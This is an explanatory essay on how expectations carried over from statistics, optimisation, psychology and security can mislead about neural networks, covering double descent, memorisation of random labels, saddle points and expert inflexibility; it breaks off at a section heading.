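# Intuitions from other fields that mislead about neural networks

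## Neural networks, and what it means to bring an intuition from another field

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers write a procedure that sets these numbers automatically. It runs the function on many examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough of these shifts, the function may be able to translate French, label photographs or hold a conversation.

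Many people who work on neural networks, or argue about them, trained in another field, such as statistics, engineering, neuroscience, software security, psychology, linguistics or biology. An *imported intuition* is an expectation about neural networks that someone formed through experience in another field. That field is the *home field*, and the fact about it that made the expectation reliable there is the *home premise*. Some imported intuitions held up when researchers tested them on networks, and others failed badly.

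### Weights, layers and training

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit, or "neuron", in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and passes the total through a simple function whose graph bends, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The whole layer computes h = f(Wx + b), where x is the input, W the table of weights, b the constants and f the bent function. The next layer does the same to h, and so on up to the output. The numbers the layers compute along the way are called activations. Without the bend in f, a single layer of weighted sums could replace a stack of a hundred layers, so adding depth would not let the network compute anything new.

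Training needs a *loss*, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For example, a network might have one weight w, which multiplies its input. If the input is 2, the right answer is 6 and w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16 at this point, so the error falls as w rises. Subtracting one tenth of the slope from w raises it to 2.6, which moves the output to 5.2 and reduces the squared error to 0.64. *Gradient descent* repeats this step for all the weights at once: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is usually called stochastic gradient descent.

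A network might reach a low loss on its training examples by storing them, so researchers hold some examples back. *Training error* is the error on the examples used in training, and *test error* is the error on those held back. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, started from the observation that the gap between the two can be remarkably small in very large networks. Physicists recalled in a review, *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019), that the success of networks trained by this old method "took everyone by surprise", since the existing theory of learning gave no reason to expect it.

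A *language model* is a network that engineers train to predict the next piece of a text. For each position, it outputs a probability for every possible next piece, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split a text into short pieces and represent each piece as a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention calculates how much each piece should draw on each earlier piece, mixes the earlier pieces' numbers in those proportions, and passes the result to ordinary layers of weighted sums.

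The first and longest phase of training, *pretraining*, uses this prediction task on an enormous body of text. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Developers then often train by reward. The model produces answers, a scorer gives each one a number, and gradient descent makes high-scoring answers more probable. The scorer may be a second network fitted to people's ratings, or an automatic check such as whether code runs. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) warned against inferring a language model's abilities from its loss. The post granted that training rewards the model for reproducing the statistics of its training text, but argued that this loss does not capture everything the model can do.

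People write a neural network's layer layout, loss, update rule and data-gathering program, but gradient descent finds the weights by search. *Against most AI risk analogies* includes a remark by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, who contrasted this with Google Maps, where a person thought about what the product should look like and wrote code to make it so. A programmer who wonders why the map software chose a route can find the lines responsible. A network's weights are only numbers, and anyone who wants to know what they do has to run experiments on them. Because the training procedure is designed and the weights are grown, habits from software engineering, which studies designed things, or from biology, which studies things that grew, may fit one part of a network but not the other.

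### Four questions to ask of an imported intuition

An argument from another field has a simple skeleton, which *Analogy bank for AI safety* sets out with the example of cigarettes. Cigarettes do harm and governments regulate them; AI is sufficiently similar to cigarettes; so governments should regulate AI. Everything hangs on "sufficiently similar", which has to mean similar in the respects that produced the conclusion. No two things are alike in all respects, so a general impression of likeness settles nothing. Four questions bring the relevant respects into view:

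1. What does the person expect of networks?
2. What made that expectation reliable in the home field?
3. Does the same fact hold for networks?
4. What did anyone measure?

A word puzzle shows how intuitions from another field work. In *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, Wiley (1997) gave 24 students sets of three words, one word at a time, and asked for a fourth that makes a familiar phrase with each. One set was *plate*, *broken*, *shot*. Someone who follows baseball sees *plate* and thinks of *home*, as in home plate, and "broken home" seems to confirm it. But *home* doesn't fit with *shot*, and the answer is *glass*. Expecting *home* is reliable at the ballpark because talk of plates there is nearly always about home plate, which isn't true in the puzzle. The twelve students who knew more baseball solved 15% of such misleading puzzles, while the twelve who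 knew less solved 40%. Both groups solved half of the puzzles that had nothing to do with baseball. The sample is tiny, but the comparison with neutral puzzles rules out the explanation that baseball fans are just worse at word games.

### How expertise misleads, and when it does not

Psychologists call this kind of blockage the *Einstellung* effect, from the German word for a mental set. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with problems about imaginary water jugs. One of them, retold in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014), is to measure exactly 100 units with jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jug, pour off 21, then pour off 3 twice. Luchins gave people five problems that could all be solved by one method, then two that could be solved by either that method or a shorter one. Over 80% kept using the longer method. When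 he then gave them a problem that only the shorter method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had skipped the first five problems.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, pointed out that five practice problems do not make someone an expert, so they studied chess players. Their test position contained a famous five-move checkmate that every trained player knows and a less familiar one in three moves. They asked 34 strong players for the shortest win. Those who missed the three-move mate then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that the famous mate no longer worked. A separate group of 12 experts, who had seen both solutions, guessed how the others would do.

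| Level | Found the short mate | Found it once the famous mate was gone | Experts' guess for the original position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 100% | not needed | none reported |
| International Master | 50% | 100% | 86% |
| Master | 18% | 100% | 74% |
| Candidate Master | 0% | 100% | 59% |

Every one of these players could find the three-move mate, but most missed it when a good familiar idea was also present, and their performance fell to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. All of them had looked for something shorter than the familiar solution. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) later tracked experts' eye movements in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* and found that the first idea kept drawing the players' attention to whatever fitted it, even while they believed they were searching for alternatives. The guesses in the last column show that people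 who knew the game well badly underestimated the effect.

Deeper knowledge protected the grandmasters. There were only six, but all of them saw the famous mate first and then found the better one within seconds. Old knowledge can also be better than none even when it misleads. In a study of bridge that Bilalić and colleagues describe, experts had more trouble than novices when the experimenters changed the deep rules of the game, but they still beat the novices at the new version.

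Stories about misled experts need checking, just as the experts do. A well-known 1995 experiment reported that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging how the surface of water lies in a tilted glass, but a more controlled replication two years later found that they were better. Solving a chess problem in a minute is also very different from changing scientific fields over several years, so nobody should assume that the percentages from one apply to the other. The chess results still give scientists a reason to distrust their own confidence, because a familiar idea that half works gives no sign that anything is wrong.

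### Does any existing field fit?

Quintin Pope, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), thinks intuitions from any other field can mislead about machine learning, because it doesn't fit the picture of any existing field. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (Pope, 2023) responds to a podcast in which Yudkowsky, a writer who considers it nearly certain that AI will end humanity, relied on comparisons with computer security and rocketry. Pope likens machine learning to quantum mechanics, where mental images of bouncing balls or waves mislead anyone who draws serious conclusions from them.

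His evidence was a list of things that work on networks but would be disastrous elsewhere. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a transformer and lose little performance, whereas a rocket wouldn't work if its fuel tank were swapped with one of its fins. They can fine-tune copies of a network on different tasks, then add together the weight changes to get one network that is good at several of the tasks. They can stitch parts of different networks together without retraining. They can also double a network's size without changing anything else, and it usually trains fine, often better than before.

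The list does show how networks differ from rockets and cryptography, but two fields are weaker support for a claim about every field. Pope himself still used a comparison in the same essay, recommending the way people acquire their values as a guide to how AI systems will acquire theirs. Others reject the premise that networks are so strange. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that decades-old frameworks can explain the best-known puzzles about how networks perform on new examples, though it grants that deep learning is different in other ways.

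The sharpest dispute is over security. Pope thinks security habits work because a clever attacker is looking for flaws, and that nobody attacks a training run in this way. Yudkowsky's earlier dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* attributes the value of these habits less to the adversary than to optimisation, the "systematic, nonrandom forces" that push a system into states its designer never imagined. Training is a search, so on this account security habits could apply to it even without an attacker. A commenter on *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* added that an AI system is itself the intelligence one has to worry about. Pope answered that the laws governing training are not trying to trick anyone, although a badly trained AI might be. The commenter agreed about the laws but still thought security habits were necessary for choosing what to train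 on. Experiments on networks alone will not resolve this, because the two sides disagree about why security thinking works in security.

People with a stake in the outcome also complain about analogies. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book warning of AI catastrophe relies on parables where it should offer evidence. They were defending their own company's work against critics who call it dangerous, which is a reason to check their objection against the book, but not to dismiss it.

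### Whose mistakes are on record

Most of the recorded cases are predictions that experts from other fields published and that later results confirmed or overturned. Few newcomers' mistakes are recorded, probably because a student who expects the wrong thing of a network usually discovers the mistake when the program runs, fixes it, and writes nothing down. The published cases can therefore show that an intuition failed, and often why, but not how many newcomers share it.

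Two of the nearer examples come from Yudkowsky, who made his name writing about AI rather than building networks. In 2008 he mocked the idea that a parallel network ought to think because the brain is parallel. Artificial neurons resemble real ones, he wrote, "the way that a ball bearing resembles a foot", and earthworms have neurons too. Some commenters on Pope's essay read this as a forecast that neural networks would fail, and others as an attack on one bad argument for them. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had also listed powerful computers running the most advanced neural-network algorithms among the dubious routes to AI, and had accepted only a mechanical copy of the brain and evolution by natural selection as routes that would work. That list makes it hard to read his posts as neutral about neural networks. But he was right that two things that share one property need not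 share another, and the four questions apply the same principle.

The other, smaller example comes from an exchange between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky took it for granted that generative adversarial networks, a method that trains two networks against each other to produce images, could not have worked on the first try, since complicated machinery seldom does. According to Pope, Ian Goodfellow, who invented the method, says it did work on the first try, in less than a day. A commenter replied that, according to rumour, many others had tried similar ideas and failed before Goodfellow succeeded. If so, his quick success may reflect his skill more than the ease of the method. Researchers rarely publish their failed attempts, so nobody can say how many there were.

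## Statistics: why more parameters than data points need not mean overfitting

A statistician who hears that a network has 1.6 million weights and 50,000 training examples has good reason to expect *overfitting*. A model with that many adjustable numbers can fit the accidents of its sample along with the real pattern, which makes its predictions on new cases worse. Statisticians learned to fear this from models with a few measured variables and one coefficient for each. Counting coefficients is a good way to foresee overfitting in those models, but a bad way in networks. Researchers agree on much of the reason, though they still disagree about how much of it anyone has explained.

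### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

Suppose an outcome y equals a true function f(x) plus random noise with variance σ². A statistician draws a training sample, fits a model f̂ to it, and predicts y at a new point x. A different sample would have produced a different f̂, so it makes sense to average the squared error over all the samples that might have come up. The average splits into squared bias, variance and noise:

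E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var[f̂(x)] + σ²

Bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth, and variance measures how much the predictions differ from one sample to the next. If the true value is 10, and half of the samples lead to a prediction of 7 and half to 11, the average prediction is 9. The squared bias is 1 and the variance is 4. With a noise variance of 1, the expected squared error is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6.

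A straight line fitted to a curved relationship has high bias and low variance. A polynomial with twenty coefficients has little bias but high variance, because it fits the noise in whatever sample it gets. Adding parameters lowers bias and raises variance, so test error follows a U-shaped curve, with the best model at the lowest point. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote the usual corollary from a standard textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman: "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

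Statistical learning theory supports the expectation with a theorem. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains it for philosophers. The theorem concerns a whole class of models, such as all straight lines, and the class's *capacity*, which is roughly its ability to fit any labels. If capacity is finite, then on a large enough sample the training error is probably close to the true error for every model in the class at once, and therefore for whichever one the fitting procedure picks. A network's capacity grows with its number of weights, and for modern networks the guarantee becomes so loose that it rules nothing out. This doesn't prove that they will fail, because the theorem covers every possible source of data, including perverse ones, and a method without that guarantee may still do well on photographs.

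Classical statisticians seldom had the chance to see the expectation fail. As Belkin and colleagues point out, they mostly worked with a small, fixed set of variables. When they used richer families of functions, they nearly always smoothed the result, which can stop a model from fitting its data exactly. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) notes that they also often measured error by how well a model would predict fresh outcomes at the same inputs as the training set. A model that fits every training outcome exactly repeats the old outcome at each input, noise included. Its expected squared error is 2σ², from the old noise plus the new, however many parameters it has, so adding parameters once the fit is exact cannot reduce this error.

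### The prediction of 1992

In 1992 Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat applied this reasoning to neural networks. They judged the networks of the day "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception and machine learning", because the trade-off between bias and variance limits every flexible method. They thought designers could get around this limit by building the important properties in by hand instead of having the networks learn them.

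In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak calls this prediction completely wrong and adds that today's successful architectures are, if anything, more general than those available in 1992. He explains the failure by contrasting statistical fitting with how a student learns calculus. In statistical fitting, irrelevant variables and mixed sources of data make learning harder. Returns also diminish, so if n examples give 90% accuracy, reaching 95% takes roughly another 3n. For the student, more exercises of more kinds help, a concept may suddenly become clear, and different textbooks lead to much the same skill. Barak thinks large networks behave more like the student, above all when engineers first train them on unlabelled data and then reuse what the networks learned for other tasks.

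He grants that training uses the mathematics and code of statistical fitting, and he doesn't claim a full theory. He also notes that some of the evidence is thin, since the plots he uses to illustrate sudden gains in ability compare only three sizes of one language model. The larger weakness is that he describes networks by comparing them to students but doesn't explain why a student-like learner should escape the variance that worried Geman and his colleagues.

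Their prediction contained two claims, that flexible networks would suffer from variance and that people would have to design the useful features. Barak's contrast applies best to the second claim, because networks learn their own internal descriptions of the data. For example, engineers design convolutional networks for image recognition to respond the same way to an object wherever it appears in the picture. Vision transformers have no such constraint, yet *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* cites a finding that, after training, they can do this even more consistently than convolutional networks. The claim about variance needs a different answer, beginning with experiments that used meaningless labels.

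### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks, and replaced every label with a random one. Nothing in the photographs could then help a model predict the labels of new photographs. They trained standard image networks on the randomly labeled photographs without changing the training settings.

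| Network and labels | Correct on training images | Correct on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception network (1.65 million weights), true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| The same network, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy. The network had memorised 50,000 arbitrary labels, which took only a little longer than learning the true ones. Networks also learned the labels of images made of random noise. On ImageNet, with over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.2% of random labels, but its test accuracy was 0.11%.

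The networks in the two rows of the table have the same number of weights and the same training procedure. Any explanation of good performance that uses only those facts would predict the same test error in both rows, so it must be wrong about one of them. Limited capacity can't be the explanation either, because the network can memorise the entire training set even when the labels are random.

*Regularisation*, meaning any device that discourages complicated fits, such as a penalty on large weights, explains little of the networks' test accuracy. The small Inception network in the table reached 85.75% without any. Adding a weight penalty and random cropping of the images raised this to 89.05%, a useful gain but a small one given that guessing would score 10%. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every training label. Test error rose steadily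 with the share of random labels and reached the level of guessing only when all of them were random. A network can therefore memorise wrong labels and still learn from the correct ones. Researchers call this *benign overfitting*, although in these experiments the random labels always did some harm.

### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues studied how test error changes as a model grows past the size at which it first fits its training data exactly. They call an exact fit *interpolation* and this size the *interpolation threshold*.

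Their cleanest experiment used 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and a two-layer network whose first layer had fixed random weights, so training adjusted only the output weights. Each random unit supplied one feature of the image. With few features, test error followed the classical U. It rose to a sharp peak at 10,000 features, one for each training example, where the model was useless for telling digits apart. Then it fell again, and with enough features it dropped below the bottom of the U. The researchers named this shape *double descent*. Physicists had described it in simpler networks three decades earlier.

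The researchers found a similar curve when they trained both layers. With 4,000 digits and ten outputs, they expected the threshold at about 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 weights, which a network of this kind reaches with roughly 50 hidden units, and the peak appeared there. However, they had started each network below the threshold from the weights of a smaller trained one, and each network above it from random weights, so this change in procedure could have caused the change in the curve. When they repeated the experiment with random starts throughout, the results varied more, but the double descent was still visible.

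Belkin and colleagues give several reasons why practitioners could have missed the peak. It occupies a narrow range of sizes, and engineers usually stop training when test error stops improving, which flattens it. Many networks also never reach the threshold. Multiplying ImageNet's million examples by its thousand classes puts the threshold at about a billion weights, more than many ImageNet networks had. Belkin and colleagues consider the classical U-shaped curve the better guide for those networks.

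### Many solutions fit, and training reaches only some of them

Models with the same number of parameters can fit the training data equally well and still make very different predictions. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 with the correct output 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (100, −98). For the new input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, these three solutions predict 1, 2 and 100. The last solution is also far more sensitive to small changes in the input.

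Gradient descent that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1) and never reaches (100, −98). The two inputs are equal, so the slope of the error is the same for both weights, and every step changes both by the same amount. Of all the pairs that fit, (1, 1) has the smallest *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for linear models in general, gradient descent on squared error converges to the minimum-norm solution when it starts from zero and takes small enough steps.

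Adding parameters can make the minimum-norm solution smaller. If the example has ten inputs equal to 1 instead of two, each weight needs to be only 0.2, and the squared norm falls from 2 to 0.4. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this effect by fitting curves to ten data points. With 40 random features, the curve had a norm of about 695 and swung up and down between the points. With 4,000 features, the norm was about 159 and the curve looked smooth. Both curves passed through all ten points, but a statistician would prefer the smoother one, even though it has a hundred times as many parameters.

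An *inductive bias* is a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. A bias toward small norm is the easiest to analyse, but it doesn't fully explain why models generalise. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear method exactly to MNIST, the solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a standard filter, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. The norm can help to compare solutions built on the same features, but when the features differ, the solution with the smaller norm may have the higher test error.

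### A worked example with 100 data points

For linear regression the whole curve can be computed. Hastie and colleagues assume that the inputs are independent with variance 1, that the true coefficients have squared norm r², and that the noise has variance σ². They write γ for the number of parameters divided by the number of data points. As both numbers grow with their ratio fixed, the expected squared error of the minimum-norm fit, leaving out the noise in the new observation, approaches

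- σ² γ / (1 − γ) when γ < 1,
- r² (1 − 1/γ) + σ² / (γ − 1) when γ > 1.

With 100 data points, r² = 1 and σ² = 1, the formulas give these approximate values:

| Parameters | Squared bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 110 | 0.09 | 10.00 | 10.09 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.01 |

At exactly 100 parameters, the formulas give an infinite error. Only one set of weights then fits the 100 noisy outcomes exactly, and it usually includes huge weights that cancel one another only on the training points. Beyond 100 parameters, many sets of weights fit exactly. The smallest of these, the minimum-norm solution, spreads the noise thinly over all the weights, so variance falls. Bias rises because 100 examples can determine the coefficients in only 100 directions. In a space of 1,000 directions, the minimum-norm solution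 sets the other 900 coefficients to zero, which on average loses 90% of the signal.

In this simple case, the large model does not beat a small one. A model that always predicts zero would score 1.00, slightly better than the one with 1,000 parameters. The formula gives 0.11 for a true relationship with ten coefficients. Small models do well here because each contains every variable that matters, which a real analyst can't assume.

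Hastie and colleagues also consider the case where part of the signal lies in variables the model leaves out. Suppose r² = 5, σ² = 1, and the missing share of the signal shrinks as (1 + γ)^−1.5 when the analyst adds variables. A model with 10 parameters then captures 13% of the signal and scores 4.93, about the best score possible with fewer than 100 parameters. A model with 350 parameters captures 90% and scores 4.33. The larger model does better, but not by much, since predicting zero scores 5.

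Their most favourable case is closer to photographs or text. A few hidden quantities determine the outcome, and every measured variable is a noisy reading of those quantities. Each additional variable helps to average out the noise. Past the interpolation threshold, error keeps falling as the model grows, and it is lowest in the limit of infinitely many parameters.

In the first two cases, a well-tuned penalty on large weights always beats the unpenalized minimum-norm fit. In the case with hidden quantities, the best penalty for a very large model shrinks to zero. Whether exact fitting is wise therefore depends on how the signal is distributed among the variables, which can't be determined from the number of parameters. These results all assume variables fixed in advance. They carry over to a network only when its weights barely move during training, and networks that learn their own features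 may behave differently.

### Does any of this call for a new theory?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise sense in which enormous networks are simple. Andrew Gordon Wilson wrote *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* largely to dispute this conclusion. He reproduces benign overfitting with a polynomial of order 150. Its loss adds to the usual error a penalty of γʲwⱼ², where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is a number above 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient on x¹⁰ is penalized 1,024 times as heavily as an equal constant term. The polynomial fits simple data with its low-order terms and uses the heavily penalized high-order terms only when it needs them, but it can still fit pure noise. In a test on three regression problems, a 15th-order polynomial with such a penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and an ordinary 15th-order polynomial at every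 sample size.

Wilson calls this preference a *soft inductive bias*. Removing the high-order terms is a hard restriction, which protects against overfitting but also rules out the true function if it is complicated. A soft bias keeps every solution available but favours some over others. Wilson thinks that increasing the size of a network strengthens its soft bias towards simple solutions, but he calls why this happens a "fascinating open question".

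He also offers a theorem. Before looking at the data, someone gives each possible model h a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every model is at most its training error plus

√[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n],

where n is the number of training examples. If the prior gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions, log 1/P(h) is roughly 0.69 times the length in bits of the compressed model. Some arithmetic shows how this differs from counting parameters. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 8,000 bits has a true error at most 24 percentage points above its training error. Writing out 1.65 million weights at 32 bits each would give a limit of about 1,900 points, which is worthless. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes can't compress below about 166,000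 bits, since it contains the labels, and its limit is above 100 points, as it should be. The theorem therefore separates the two rows of the random-label table, which the parameter count could not do. Wilson cites a calculation of this kind that limits the error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR-10 to 16.6%.

Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that appeals to simplicity explain as much as they seem to. Classical theory proves that simple *classes* of models generalise. Newer accounts instead apply the word "simplicity" to a property of the single trained model, such as a small norm or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues say that no theorem connects such a property to good predictions, and that using the same word for both ideas makes this easy to miss.

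Wilson's inequality doesn't fully meet the objection, even though it is a theorem about individual models. It holds for any prior fixed in advance, including one that gives most of its weight to bizarre functions, so simplicity plays no special part in the proof. The inequality is useful because trained networks have both short descriptions and low training error on real data, which is an empirical fact about networks and the world. An engineer can use it to explain why a particular trained network can be trusted, but it doesn't explain why training keeps producing networks of that kind.

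Wilson concludes that networks with more parameters than data points can generalize because good solutions occupy far more of the space of possible weights than bad ones. A popular alternative explanation credits the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, but he cites experiments in which gradient descent on the full training set did nearly as well. In other experiments he cites, researchers drew weights at random until they found a set with low loss, and the resulting networks also made competitive predictions.

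Curth and colleagues also defend the classical curve, but with a different argument. They re-examined the experiments in which Belkin's group had found double descent outside neural networks. One of these used decision trees, which sort examples into "leaves" and predict the average of each leaf. The experiment first added leaves to a single tree until no more would fit, then averaged more and more trees. Plotting error against the total number of leaves puts both ways of growing the model on one axis, and the second descent starts exactly where the experiment switches from adding leaves to adding trees. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier. They found a similar switch in linear regression. Up to n parameters, adding parameters increases the number of directions the model fits, while beyond n, more parameters improve the choice of directions without increasing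 their number.

They then replaced the raw count with an effective number of parameters. All these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training outcomes. To calculate the effective number, they squared the weights for each new input, added up the squares, multiplied by n, and averaged the results over the new inputs. A method that copies the single nearest training example has n effective parameters, and one that averages the ten nearest has n/10. When they plotted test error against this number, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

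For the regression table above, this definition gives about 100, 900, 1,000, 100 and 11 effective parameters, so the model with 1,000 weights is by far the least flexible of the five in its predictions. But the measure tracks variance and ignores bias, so the models with 50 and 200 weights both come out at 100 even though their errors are 1.00 and 1.50. Computing it also requires the trained model, so it can't replace the parameter count as a warning before training.

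Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks, so their work doesn't prove that the U-curve holds for such networks. They also reject a measure that Wilson uses for intuition, the number of directions in weight space along which the loss curves steeply. In linear regression, they say, this number doesn't fall once there are more parameters than data points, so it can't explain the second descent. In a later essay, Wilson nevertheless describes it as falling in linear models too. Neither side believes that the raw number of parameters measures how complicated a fitted model is, and this agreement is more useful to a newcomer than their disagreements.

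### Where overfitting is still a danger

Neural networks do memorise training data. A network that can store 50,000 random labels can also store mislabelled examples or private details, and a good average test score won't show this.

Repeating training data makes overfitting easier. When a language model first sees a passage, its loss on that passage is a fair measure of how well it predicts new text, because no earlier training step has used the passage. On a second pass, training loss starts to understate the model's loss on new text. In the random-label experiments, Zhang and colleagues report that the networks began to fit the labels only after several passes through the training set. A developer who runs short of fresh data and repeats existing data should therefore expect a gap between training and test error to return, and needs held-out text to detect it.

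Wilson observes that large language models often have fewer parameters than training examples in pretraining, in which case the puzzle of this section doesn't arise. Fine-tuning can reverse the ratio. A model with a billion weights may be pretrained on hundreds of billions of pieces of text, then fine-tuned on a thousand chosen examples, several times over. It helps that pretraining leaves the model with weights that already work, but the results on double descent don't guarantee that it will learn the intended lesson from a thousand examples rather than their quirks.

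Training for too long can also lower test accuracy. Without regularisation, the ImageNet network of Zhang and colleagues reached 63.16% test accuracy during training but finished at 59.80%. They saw no such decline on CIFAR-10, so what holds for one dataset may not hold for another.

They warn that the higher ImageNet figure was obtained by using the test set to pick the best moment in training, so a fair measurement would need another test set that nobody had used. The problem grows with every comparison. If a hundred models guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, they will average 50%, but the best of them will typically score about 54%. This argument is as sound for networks as for other statistical models, because it concerns how people choose a model, whatever kind of model it is.

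### Mistakes a statistician is likely to make

The most damaging mistake is to shrink the network until it has fewer weights than there are examples. This can put the model right beside the peak in test error, where it has just enough parameters to fit the noise but none to spare for a smoother fit. An analyst who tries a few sizes, sees error rise and stops there will conclude that the textbook was right. It is better to include sizes well beyond the point of exact fit and compare them on held-out data. Selection formulas that penalise the number of parameters will mislead for the same reason.

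It is also a mistake to treat zero training error as a diagnosis of overfitting. A neural network with zero training error may do very well on test data or no better than chance, so its test error has to be checked.

A subtler error is to assume that more data can never hurt. If the model in the regression example keeps 110 parameters while the sample size varies, the formula gives an error of 1.4 with 50 data points, 10.1 with 100, and 1.2 with 200. Going from 50 to 100 data points makes the error about seven times larger because it moves the model next to its interpolation threshold. A penalty on large weights, a remedy statisticians already know, lowers this peak in error.

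People who have just heard about double descent tend to make the opposite mistake and stop using regularisation. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues got 77.84% test accuracy with the usual regularisers and 59.80% without them.

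## Optimisation theory: local minima and safe step sizes

A specialist in numerical optimisation, the study of how computers find the lowest point of a function, would have had little reason to expect the image networks to memorise 50,000 random labels, as they did. Gradient descent moves downhill, so it can stop in any hollow, and a network's loss is not *convex*, meaning that it isn't shaped like a single bowl. The specialist is therefore likely to expect training to get stuck in a poor *local minimum*, a point lower than everything near it but much higher than the best point elsewhere. The specialist is also likely to expect training to diverge unless the step size stays below 2 divided by the curvature of the loss.

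### Saddle points in high dimensions

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) that the usual picture of a non-convex loss, a wiggly curve with many hollows, is misleading when the function has many variables. Where the slope is zero, the function can curve up or down in each direction, and a local minimum has to curve up in all of them. A point where it curves up in some directions and down in others is a *saddle point*, like the top of a mountain pass, and the loss can still decrease from there. If a coin toss decided each direction, a point with zero slope would be a minimum half the time with one weight, about once in a thousand with ten, and about once in 10³⁰ with a hundred.

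Real curvatures aren't independent coin tosses, but physicists who studied random functions of many variables reached a similar result. They also found that flat points where the function's value is high nearly always have many downward directions, while local minima lie close to the lowest value of all. Dauphin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images. They found that flat points with higher error had a larger share of directions that curved down. The network was tiny, and a network's loss is not a random function, so this supports the argument without settling it for large models.

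Saddle points also slow gradient descent. Take the function 5x² − y², which has a saddle at (0, 0), and start at (1, 0.1). A gradient descent step of size 0.05 moves to (0.5, 0.11). Both changes lower the function, but y grows by only 10% per step, so escape is slow. In a network, this produces a long plateau in the loss that looks like a local minimum.

Newton's method, a standard way to speed up slow progress, divides the slope in each direction by the curvature in that direction. This gives 10/10 = 1 for x and −0.2/−2 = 0.1 for y. The method subtracts these values from the starting point, which puts it on the saddle. Dauphin and colleagues proposed dividing by the absolute value of the curvature instead, which moves y away from the saddle, from 0.1 to 0.2.

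### What extra weights do to local minima

Poor local minima exist in small networks, and gradient descent does reach them. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) studied this with a common setup in which a "student" network learns to match the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. It reports that when the student had as many hidden units as the teacher, many runs ended at one of a few distinct loss levels above zero, each belonging to a family of poor minima. With 17 teacher units, adding two units to the student was enough to make these minima rare, and most runs ended near zero loss.

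Adding units to a network doesn't always remove its poor local minima. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) constructs a teacher network with three units and two inputs for which a poor local minimum remains no matter how wide the student network is. The result covers only students whose output weights must be positive, and it doesn't show that training is likely to end at that minimum.

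Guarantees that cover ordinary weight penalties need enormous networks. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) found that poor minima became rare in a two-layer network only once its width exceeded 4 × [C(n−1, 0) + … + C(n−1, d−1)], where n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b things from a. For 50 examples with five inputs each, that is 926,104 hidden units. Below the threshold, about a tenth of the regions sampled in the experiments could still contain a poor minimum. Practical networks are far narrower than this, so the evidence that they train well comes more from experience than from theorems. That experience includes the random-label experiments, where networks fitted every label, which they could not have done if they were stuck in a poor minimum.

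### Paths between separately trained networks

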